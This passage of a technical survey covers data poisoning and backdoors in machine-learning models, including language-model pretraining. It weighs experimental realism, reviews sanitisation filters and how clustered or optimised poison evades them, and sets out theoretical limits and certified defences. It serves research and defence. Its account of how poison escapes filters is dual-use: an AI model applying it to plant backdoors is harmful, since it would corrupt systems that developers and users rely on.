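$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The hidden-trigger paper used ten trials with random pairs of classes on CIFAR-10. A 70% success rate in ten trials has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for each of these results, which gives a standard error of less than 5 points.

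They also showed that researchers can't compare attacks by poisoning rate alone, because the size of the dataset can change which attack does better. They kept the rate at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%.

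Some attacks still worked in the benchmark. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the feature extractor, and gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time against networks trained from scratch. Preparing the poison on several networks raised feature collision's success rate against unknown networks from 17% to 69% when 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images were poisoned. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the attacks pose no practical threat but that some recent ones deserve concern.

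### Where experiments still differ from real attacks

Later experiments have corrected some of these problems, but most still give the attacker access that a real attacker would have to obtain, because researchers usually add poison directly to a finished training set. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would need about 385 million attempts to match the main experiment by Hu and colleagues. A state that controls many websites would have better options, but the experiment doesn't measure how well they would work.

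Realistic poisoning rates depend on where the data comes from. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The most common source supplied between 5 and 14, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled 10% of the images in one class would control only 0.01% of a dataset with 1,000 equal classes. Many attacks on image classifiers need far more than that, and Shejwalkar and colleagues raised a similar objection to the poisoning rates assumed in federated learning research. But low rates don't rule out every attack, since the one by Carlini and Terzis needed only three of 3 million image-caption pairs.

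Experiments on language models tend to use small or partly trained models. Studies have produced conflicting results on how model size affects the persistence of poisoning, so extrapolating from them to the largest models is mostly guesswork. Many experiments also leave out either data filtering before training or post-training, and the experiment in which 250 poisoned documents were enough left out both.

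Some metrics can make a weak attack look strong, such as one that counts a test as successful if the model shows the target behaviour in any of 32 attempts. A clean model that shows the behaviour in 1% of independent attempts would score 27.5% on this metric. Hu and colleagues avoided being misled in this way by also testing clean models.

A realistic evaluation would report:

- how the attacker gets poison into the data, what this costs, and how many attempts fail;
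- the poison count and the poisoning rate, with results for several sizes of training set;
- the size of the model and how its training compares with that of a commercial one;
- the effect after normal filtering and full post-training;
- success per attempt as well as in repeated attempts, with the same figures for a clean model and for inputs without the trigger;
- the number of targets and separate training runs, and how much the results varied;
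- whether the developer's ordinary tests would have noticed anything, and whether the attack still works after the attacker adapts to the defences.

The number of tests matters most when success is rare. Suppose a poisoned model runs a harmful command in 3 of 1,000 attempts and a clean model in none of 1,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, zero successes in $n$ attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$. The clean model's true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, the same as the rate observed in the poisoned model. The researchers would need many more attempts before they could attribute the command to the poison.

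## Finding and removing poisoned examples

A developer who suspects poisoning can delete suspicious examples before training, a step known as data sanitisation. Most methods give each example a suspicion score, delete those above a threshold and train on the rest. Every score relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to design examples that violate it.

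### Distance from the class centre

The simplest score is an example's distance from the mean of its class. In the earlier example with negatives at −1 and positives at +1, a mislabelled point at +11 moved the mean of the negatives to +1. The correctly labelled negatives are 2 away from that mean and the poison is 10 away, so a filter still finds the poison despite the distorted mean.

With more features, a "sphere" filter measures the distance from the class mean $\mu_y$ in all directions. A "slab" filter measures it only along the line between the two class means:

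$$s_{\text{sphere}} = \|x - \mu_y\|, \qquad s_{\text{slab}} = \big|(x - \mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})\big|$$

Both filters assume that a point must lie far from the centre to do much harm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage is possible when the assumption is wrong. Suppose an attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points to $n$ clean ones, and let $F$ be the set of points the filter accepts. Training minimises the loss on the clean and poisoned points together. Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean points can't exceed that total, which gives an approximate bound:

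$$\text{loss on clean data} \;\lesssim\; \min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

If some model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.5 on any point the filter accepts, then 3% poison can't raise the trained model's average loss on the clean data above 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.035. The bound covers simple classifiers such as support vector machines. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data and that deleting clean outliers does little harm.

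How well the filters worked depended on the dataset. With filters that used the true class centres, Steinhardt and colleagues found that two image tasks were safe even when they added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Error stayed at or below 4%, and the certified limits were 7% for telling 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to make harmful examples that the filters would accept.

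In practice, defenders have to estimate the centres from data that may include poison. With 30% poison, the attack moved the estimated centres enough to raise the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. With 5% poison or less, both image tasks remained safe.

### Disagreement with neighbours

Nearest-neighbour checks look for labels that differ from those of similar examples. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) find the $k$ training examples most similar to each example. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, they give the example that label. With $k = 10$ and a threshold of 0.5, an image labelled 1 would be relabelled 7 if eight of its neighbours were 7s.

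The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and let an attacker flip the most damaging 20% of the labels. Without a defence, error rose by a factor of 2.8 to 6 across three datasets. Relabelling brought error back to about its clean level on two datasets and to slightly above it on the third. Relabelling also made models trained on clean data slightly worse, because it changed some correct labels.

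The same idea can expose some clean-label poison if the defender compares features instead of pixels. For example, a feature-collision poison might look like a dog and have the label "dog", but its features are close to those of fish. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour defence of this kind against feature collision and convex polytope attacks. Comparing either pixels or features works only if clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in each neighbourhood, and an attacker can prevent that by placing many poisoned examples close together.

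### How clustered poison escapes

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past five filters. These were the sphere and slab filters and three others, which delete points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, points with a high training loss, and points outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter deleted 5% of each class. Older attacks that were not designed to evade the filters failed, but the new attacks, with poison equal to 3% of the clean data, raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

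An attacker can defeat the last three filters by clustering the poisoned points. A single point 10 units from everything else has a fifth-nearest neighbour 10 units away, but if the attacker adds six copies, each has its fifth-nearest neighbour at distance zero. A cluster also has more influence on the model's fit than a single point, which lowers the training loss of its points, and it can pull one of the main directions of variation towards itself. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering need not weaken an attack on support vector machines or logistic regression, because the attacker can produce any parameters achievable with poison spread across the accepted region by placing poison at only two locations, one per class. Adding a little random noise to the copies stops the defender from simply deleting duplicates.

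Clustering the poisoned points doesn't help an attacker get past the sphere and slab filters, because poisoning 3% of the data hardly moves the class means. But the attacker can calculate the filters' limits and search for the most damaging points within them. One version of the attack makes training settle at harmful parameters chosen in advance, as gradient cancelling does. The trained model fits these poisoned points well, so checking for high loss doesn't reveal them.

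The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method, and the victims were linear classifiers. The filters still helped somewhat. Without the sphere filter, the attacker could have placed points at any distance and changed the model however they wanted. One of the attacks barely affected the classifier for 1s and 7s, as the 2017 bound had predicted.

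### Measuring what an example does

A defender can also judge an example by its effect on the model instead of its appearance. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, presents both an attack on spam filters and a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. The defence trains one filter on 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email, then compares their mistakes on 50 validation emails. It does this five times with different emails and rejects the suspect if the average increase in mistakes is large.

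Each attack email stuffed with dictionary words made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails on average, while ordinary spam emails each added at most 4.4 errors. A threshold between these two values caught all the attack emails and flagged no others. However, the defence failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because that message wasn't in the validation set. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) likewise found that most poisoned examples with a small effect on accuracy got through, even when the defence took the attacker's target into account. Backdoors are hard to detect for the same reason, since the defender has no validation examples that contain the trigger.

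Retraining once per example is also far too slow for a large network. Influence estimates replace it with a calculation like the one attackers use to improve their poison. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, deleting example $z$ changes the parameters by about

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z)$$

and multiplying by the slope of the validation loss gives the effect on accuracy. Take the single-number model with nine labels of 10 and one of 20, which predicts 11. With a loss of half the squared error, $H = 1$ and the gradient for the odd label is 11 − 20 = −9. The formula therefore predicts that deleting this label would lower the output by 0.9 to 10.1, close to the true answer of 10.

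Ranking examples by their influence on validation loss also misses targeted attacks. A defender who has already seen a suspicious output can instead look for the examples that most affected that output. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out that outlier filters don't use such information and may therefore flag unusual but harmless examples. Measuring the influence of one example at a time can also fail when many poisoned examples have the same effect. If 500 images train a network to respond to the same trigger, deleting any one of them barely changes the network's behavior.

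### Traces in the network's features

A trigger that covers one pixel barely changes an image, but a network that has learned the backdoor pays a lot of attention to that pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore train a network on the suspect data and search its features. For each class, they

1. compute the features $R(x_i)$ of every example and subtract the class mean $\bar R$;
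2. find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector;
3. score each example by $\big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$;
4. delete the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the most poison they expect, and retrain.

Suppose a class has four clean examples with features (0, 1), four with (0, −1) and two poisoned ones with (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). Subtracting it moves the clean examples to (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the poisoned ones to (4, 0), so the data vary most along the horizontal axis. Squaring each example's horizontal coordinate gives a score of 1 for the clean examples and 16 for the poisoned ones.

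On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images, equal to 5% of one class, made a network misclassify about 90% of images with the trigger. The method removed many of the poisoned images, often all of them, and the trigger had almost no effect on the retrained network. The same calculation didn't work on raw pixels.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation in any direction and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. For the guarantee to apply, the means must be about $11\sigma$ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned and about $77\sigma$ apart when 0.1% is, so the condition is much harder to meet when poisoned examples are rare.

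Activation clustering looks for a similar separation. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) records the output of the network's last hidden layer for every training example, reduces it to fewer dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. Even a clean class is split in two, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster contains poison. A clean class tends to split about evenly, whereas a class with 10% poison splits roughly 10 to 90. A slower check is to retrain without the suspect cluster and use the new model to classify it. If the model mostly gives the examples another label, such as "stop sign" for images labelled as speed limits, they are probably poisoned.

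In tests on digits, road signs and film reviews, poisoned and clean examples ended up in different clusters more than 99% of the time. But those tests used conspicuous triggers with wrong labels, and both methods can fail against subtler attacks. The 2021 overview reports that activation clustering performs poorly against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures under easy conditions, in which the filter was given the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

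### Why every filter needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) attributes these failures to a common cause. Statisticians can identify outliers when they know what clean data look like, for example that measurements follow a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things in hats as cats. A similar dataset could arise without an attack if people liked to photograph cats in hats, and a filter that uses only the data has no basis for deleting the hats in one case and keeping them in the other. Some triggers exist without an attacker. In ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model predict "tennis ball", and in CIFAR-10, adding antlers can make it predict "deer".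 *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural backdoors like these and found that sets of clean images often looked more suspicious than sets with backdoor images.

Detection is still possible under this argument, but defenders have to choose an assumption or use outside information, such as where each example came from. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding a training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use that instead.

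To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a formula that predicts each output from the examples included in training. They then searched for a group of examples that strongly support one another. Studying groups can get around the masking problem, but it doesn't do so automatically. In one test with 5% poison, every random half contained so many poisoned images that a few more made no difference, so the researchers had to use random subsets containing 30% of the data instead.

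The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for four of the eight attacks. Without a defence, the models scored 86–87% on ordinary images, so a successful filter should raise accuracy on triggered images to nearly that level. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't help a model classify clean ones.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
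|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% poison | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| Wrong labels, 5% poison | 11% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean labels, altered images, 5% poison | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean labels, trigger only, 10% poison | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Spectral signatures did far worse against poisoned examples with wrong labels in these tests than in the original ones, which shows how much a filter's success depends on the trigger, the network and the amount of poison. Only the strongest-feature method worked in all four cases, but it required training 100,000 models to clean one dataset, which few developers could afford.

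### Screening text for language models

Text filters that look for odd wording catch rare trigger words more easily than triggers made of ordinary language. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that deletes words with unusually high perplexity from a model's inputs. A backdoor triggered by a writing style still worked more than 92% of the time on all four datasets, because no single word stood out.

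Their own filter examines the gradient that each example would produce in the model's output layer. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values $\sigma_j$ show how its size is divided among different directions. The filter computes

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

With two directions, a 99:1 division gives $H = 0.08$ and an even division gives $H = 1$. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have higher values because they have to train the model on both the normal task and the link between trigger and response. The filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't need the poisoned examples to form a recognisable cluster.

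The filter caught every poisoned example in tests on question-answering data. Its reported scores on one dataset with 10% poison imply that 42–46% of the examples it flagged were clean, which means it wrongly flagged about 8–10% of all clean examples. All the attacks made the model add the same malicious link to its answers, so poison with more ordinary answers might be harder to detect.

A language model can also read each example and judge whether it looks harmful or out of place. This works only if the harm is visible in a single example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones, then tested several anomaly detectors and a language model that checked relevance, safety and privacy. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, because these read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject. Draganov and colleagues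 report that one fine-tuning attack survived all eleven data-level defences they tested.

### A few hundred documents among millions

The size of pretraining corpora also makes false positives a problem. Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would remove about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about one in 400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

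A developer who only wants to prevent the attack can delete everything flagged. This removes 0.1% of the corpus, much less than ordinary quality filters discard, and leaves two or three poisoned documents. Even 100 weren't enough for the attack to work in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues. Deletion would do more harm if the false alarms were concentrated in one kind of text, such as a rare language. A developer who wants to know whether an attack took place has to examine the flagged documents, which would take more than 3,300 hours at two minutes each.

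An attacker would need to get 25,000 poisoned documents into the corpus for 250 to survive a filter that removes 99% of them. An attacker who can run the filter could more easily test documents in advance and publish only those that pass.

No filter described here has shown such accuracy on realistic pretraining poison. If the filter by Zhao and colleagues wrongly flagged 9% of web documents, it would remove 9 million of the 100 million. Speed is less of an obstacle, because at the reported 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one machine could score 100 million short texts in 23 to 58 days, though many web documents are longer.

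Methods that compare examples within a class don't fit web text well, because it has no class labels. If a developer treated the whole corpus as one class, 250 poisoned documents in 100 million would be so rare that the guarantee by Tran and colleagues would require a gap of about 1,550 standard deviations. If they first sorted the documents by topic and all the poison fell into a group of 100,000, the required gap would shrink to about 49 standard deviations.

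Published tests have mostly used much smaller datasets. In one of the largest, Huang, Erfani and colleagues searched about 3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. Souly and colleagues list filtering before pretraining as a direction for future work. Hu and colleagues recommend screening for poison, using more text from trusted sources, and giving anonymous web text less weight. The last two measures can help even when nobody can recognise the poison.

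## What can be proved, and training methods with guarantees

A filter works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the way its designer assumed. Other methods limit the damage poison can do without having to recognise it. Some are proven to do so for any poison up to a stated amount. Theorists have also proved that no method can work beyond certain amounts of poison.

### The error an attacker can always force

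Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, worked out how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate. If each training example has a chance $\eta$ of coming from the attacker, a learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ on every possible distribution of data only if

$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error below 10%, the attacker's share must be less than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

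The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose there are only four possible inputs, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $x$, and two candidate rules. Both rules label $v$ positive and $x$ negative. The first rule labels $u$ positive and $w$ negative, and the second does the reverse. Under either rule, the rarer input in each class makes up 10% of that class.

The learner collects 110 examples labeled positive, 10 of them from the attacker. If the first rule is true, the 100 honest examples are 90 copies of $v$ and 10 of $u$, and the attacker adds 10 of $w$. If the second is true, the honest examples are 90 of $v$ and 10 of $w$, and the attacker adds 10 of $u$. In both cases the learner receives 90 of $v$, 10 of $u$ and 10 of $w$. The attacker can do the same with the negative examples. The learner then has to guess which rule is true, and a wrong guess means an error of at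 least 10%, however much data or computing power it has.

A learner can come close to this limit. Kearns and Li also showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples is good enough whenever $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation. Random mistakes are much less harmful. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any accuracy even if almost half the labels are randomly wrong, whereas the error essentially cannot fall below the share of the data that an adversary controls.

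That floor is low when poison is rare, since an attacker with 0.01% of the data can force an average error of only about 0.01%. But an average doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong, and a targeted attacker cares about only one input.

### Estimating an average from contaminated data

Statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. In Peter Huber's contamination model, a share $1-\eta$ of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution and the rest can be anything. Suppose the clean values follow a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker makes 5% of the data equal to 1,000. The mean of the whole set is 59.5, but the median is about 10.07. Raising the poisoned values to a million would move the mean much further but would not change the median.

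No method can guarantee a smaller error here than the median's 0.07. Two bell curves whose means are 0.13 apart overlap so much that 5% contamination can make them look identical, as in the argument with two rules. Any estimate must therefore be at least 0.066 away from one of the two means.

Small errors in each feature add up when there are many features. If the attacker shifts the median of each of 10,000 features by 0.066, the combined distance from the true mean is $0.066 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 6.6$. For decades, the known methods that avoided this growth needed too much computation to be practical. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presented some of the first efficient ones.

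Their filtering approach relies on the fact that poison can't move the mean far without also increasing the spread. If 5% of the points are to move the mean by one standard deviation in some direction, they must lie about 20 standard deviations away in that direction. This raises the variance there from 1 to about

$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 20^2 \approx 20$$

The filter finds the direction with the largest variance. If that variance is more than clean data could produce, the filter removes points that lie far out in that direction and searches again. Once no direction has a variance above 1.2, for example, 5% poison can move the mean by only about 0.11 by the same calculation, regardless of the number of features.

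The defender has to know roughly how widely the clean data spread, which is a reasonable assumption for bell-shaped measurements but much less so for photographs or web pages. The spectral filter of Tran and colleagues applies one round of this procedure to a network's features. Robust averaging rules in federated learning, such as Krum and the trimmed mean, deal with the same problem.

### When the attacker knows the test input

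An attacker who knows which input matters can concentrate all the poison on it. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked out how much this helps when some available rule fits the clean data perfectly. If the attacker can replace a share $\eta$ of the training set, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to

$$d\,\eta$$

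where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination, and for straight lines in a plane it is 3.

The factor $d$ arises because the attacker can choose different poison for each test input. Suppose there are $d$ rare inputs, each making up slightly less than $\eta$ of the data, and the label of one gives no information about the labels of the others. An untargeted attacker has enough poison to outnumber the correctly labeled examples of only one rare input. A targeted attacker can do this for whichever one is tested, so all of them are vulnerable. With $d = 100$ and 0.01% poison, the vulnerable share is around 1%, compared with about 0.01% under an untargeted attack.

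The result is worse if even the best rule makes some errors. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for any learner that makes no random choices, there is a problem on which an attack can raise the learner's error to at least twice the best rule's.

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) had earlier shown that if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset, anything learnable without an attack remains learnable. If it grows in proportion to the dataset, an attacker can in the worst case make a linear classifier fail on nearly every test input. In the paper's experiments, more accurate models such as convolutional networks were often easier to attack, and two common ways of discouraging a network from memorising its data didn't help.

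Poisoned data can be dangerous even when every label is correct. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who can add any number of correctly labelled examples. Such an attacker can't raise the overall error much, but may still be able to choose which inputs the model gets wrong.

In one example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label is always negative, and the learner is told only that any positive numbers form a single interval. One learner predicts the longest positive interval that fits the data, which is the widest gap between training points. With 1,000 random points, that gap covers less than 1% of the line. But an attacker who wants a particular number misclassified can add correctly labelled negative points everywhere except around that number, until the gap containing it is the widest. Every number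 outside the training set is therefore vulnerable. A learner that predicts the shortest interval that fits the data avoids the problem, because adding correctly labelled examples never causes it to make new mistakes.

Linear classifiers are harder to protect. Blum and colleagues proved that with two or more features, no learner can keep the vulnerable share small if data may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. A guaranteed gap between the classes makes protection possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. A support vector machine needs exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds only one point. If the attacker can add at most $t$ points, a suitable learner needs roughly $dt/\varepsilon$ examples to keep the vulnerable share below $\varepsilon$. This matches the result of Hanneke and colleagues, in which $t$ poisoned examples among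 $m$ leave a vulnerable share of around $dt/m$.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

These theorems describe whole classes of problems. A certified defence calculates, for each prediction, how much of the training data an attacker would have to change to alter that prediction. The bound by Steinhardt and colleagues limits a model's average loss, so it doesn't protect any particular prediction.

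The simplest defence with a provable guarantee for neural networks is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The developer divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that receives the most votes. Each example belongs to only one part, so adding or removing one example can change at most one vote.

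Suppose that 100 models vote, and 60 choose "stop sign", 30 choose "speed limit" and 10 choose something else. The attacker does best by turning "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes, since each one closes the gap by two. After 15 corrupted parts the vote is 45 to 45. If "stop sign" wins ties, the answer hasn't changed, and the attacker needs a sixteenth. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the certificate is

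$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes if the winner also wins ties. If the runner-up wins ties, the gap counts as one vote smaller, which would give 14 here.

A hash function assigns each example to a part, using a number computed from the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values. If they had assigned images to the parts in rotation, one extra image at the start would have moved every later image to a different part. They also fixed the order of the examples and the random seed within each part, so that the same data always produce the same model. Changing an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another.

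The proof assumes nothing about what poison looks like. It counts a model as compromised if its part of the training data contains even one altered example. It also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, provided that the trigger wouldn't have fooled models trained on clean data. The developer doesn't need a clean training set, since the certificate limits how much two datasets can differ and holds whichever of them is the clean one. The certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

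The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs (GTSRB). The certified number is the largest attack for which half the test images are both correctly classified and certified. The last column is their training time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

| Dataset | Attacker can | Parts | Accuracy | Certified changes | Training time on one processor |
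|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| GTSRB | Add or remove images | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | Flip labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |
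| GTSRB | Flip labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 | 5.2 hours |

Splitting the training set into more parts allows larger certificates, because a certificate from $k$ models can never cover more than $k/2$ changes. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, and on CIFAR-10 this loss outweighs the gain. Nine images are 0.018% of the training set, far fewer than the 500 that many published attacks on CIFAR-10 use. Even this guarantee requires accepting 70% accuracy, while ResNet-18 trained on all the data reaches about 95%.

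The results are much better when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then use general features learned from all the images without labels, and takes labels only from its own part of the data. In the most extreme case, telling 1s from 7s, the method certified 95.5% of test images against 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007. The images probably separate into two groups without labels, so a model needs very few labels to tell which group is which. These results don't apply if the attacker can also add images, and the training times don't include the time spent learning the shared features.

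Later methods get stronger guarantees from voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data more finely and gives each piece to several models in a fixed pattern. Bagging trains each model on a random sample, and its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Collective certificates cover many predictions at once, and they can be stronger because an attacker has to change all the predictions with the same set of poisoned data.

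### Guarantees from noise and privacy

Adding randomness to training can also limit what an attacker gains from each change. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to labels using a form of randomised smoothing, which researchers first used against evasion attacks. Their method is equivalent to randomly flipping each training label with a fixed probability, training a classifier, repeating this many times and taking the most common prediction.

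Suppose there are two classes and the developer flips each label with probability 0.4. If an attacker changes one label, any particular noisy training set becomes at most $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ times as likely as before. An answer that only 5% of the classifiers gave can therefore rise to at most 7.5% after one change and $5\% \times 1.5^5 \approx 38\%$ after five. Since 38% is still a minority, this calculation certifies that five changes cannot alter the majority answer, and more careful calculations can certify more changes.

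Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the repeated training by using linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the average result directly. According to Levine and Feizi, this method certified half the CIFAR-10 test images against 175 wrong labels. Partition aggregation later handled more than twice as many. On MNIST, Rosenfeld's method certified images against fewer than 200 wrong labels, with accuracy below 60%.

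Smoothing over the images has been much weaker. Levine and Feizi describe a method whose best certificate, for a training set of 13,007 digit images, covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across the whole set. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine random sampling of the examples with noise in the images, the labels and the test input. Their certificate has separate limits for the number of altered examples, the size of the changes to images and labels, and the size of the trigger. A developer can therefore calculate a guarantee against an attacker who changes a few images slightly, without assuming that the attacker can change those images without limit.

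Differential privacy works in the same way, although its original purpose was to keep a model from revealing individual records. A training method $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D') \in S) \le e^{\lambda}\, P(M(D) \in S) + \delta$$

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes $\lambda$, usually written $\varepsilon$, as the privacy leakage and $\delta$ as a small allowance for failure. With $\delta = 0$, changing $r$ examples can multiply the probability of a result by at most $e^{r\lambda}$. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and 2% of training runs give the attacker's answer, then 32 changes can raise that to at most 49%. With $\lambda = 3$, one change can raise it to at most 40%, and for two changes the bound is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

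A useful guarantee therefore needs strong privacy, which requires a lot of noise during training and usually lowers accuracy. The guarantee also applies to probabilities over many training runs, whereas a developer who trains once gets a single random outcome. Rose and Oprea trace how researchers have improved these bounds, from guarantees for overall accuracy in 2019 to guarantees for single predictions in 2023 and more efficient calculations for private gradient-based training in 2026.

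### Following every possible training run

Ensembles and noise change how the developer trains the model. Sosnin and colleagues instead certify an ordinary training run by calculating a region that contains every set of parameters an attacker could have produced. If all the models in the region give the same answer to an input, the attacker can't change that answer.

For example, suppose the single-number model starts at $c = 10$ with ten labels, all equal to 10, and each training step moves $c$ halfway to the mean of the labels. An attacker can replace one label with any value from 0 to 20, so the mean can be anywhere from 9 to 11. After one step, $c$ must be between 9.5 and 10.5. After two steps, it must be between 9.25 and 10.75, and it can never leave the range from 9 to 11.

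Tracking only upper and lower limits gives a wider range. Each step subtracts half of $(c - \text{mean})$ from $c$, and the simplest calculation treats the two appearances of $c$ as if their values could differ. It gives a range of 8.75 to 11.25 after the second step and 7.6 to 12.4 after the third. The range is still valid, but it keeps growing until it is useless. Sosnin and colleagues get tighter limits with optimisation methods that need more computation.

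This approach covers attackers who change many examples slightly and those who replace a few completely. An earlier version, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), applied to any model trained with common gradient methods. Since the limits can widen at every step, long training runs are a challenge, including those for large language models, which take a very large number of steps.

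### Robust training without proof

Developers can also make training more resistant without proving anything. Gradient clipping limits how far one example can pull the parameters. In the earlier example with nine labels of 10 and one of 160, ordinary training gives 25. If each example's gradient can't exceed 1, training settles where

$$9(c - 10) = 1$$

which gives $c = 10.11$. This is essentially the estimator that Huber proposed for contaminated data. But clipping does little against poison whose gradients have an ordinary size and point in a harmful direction, as in gradient matching.

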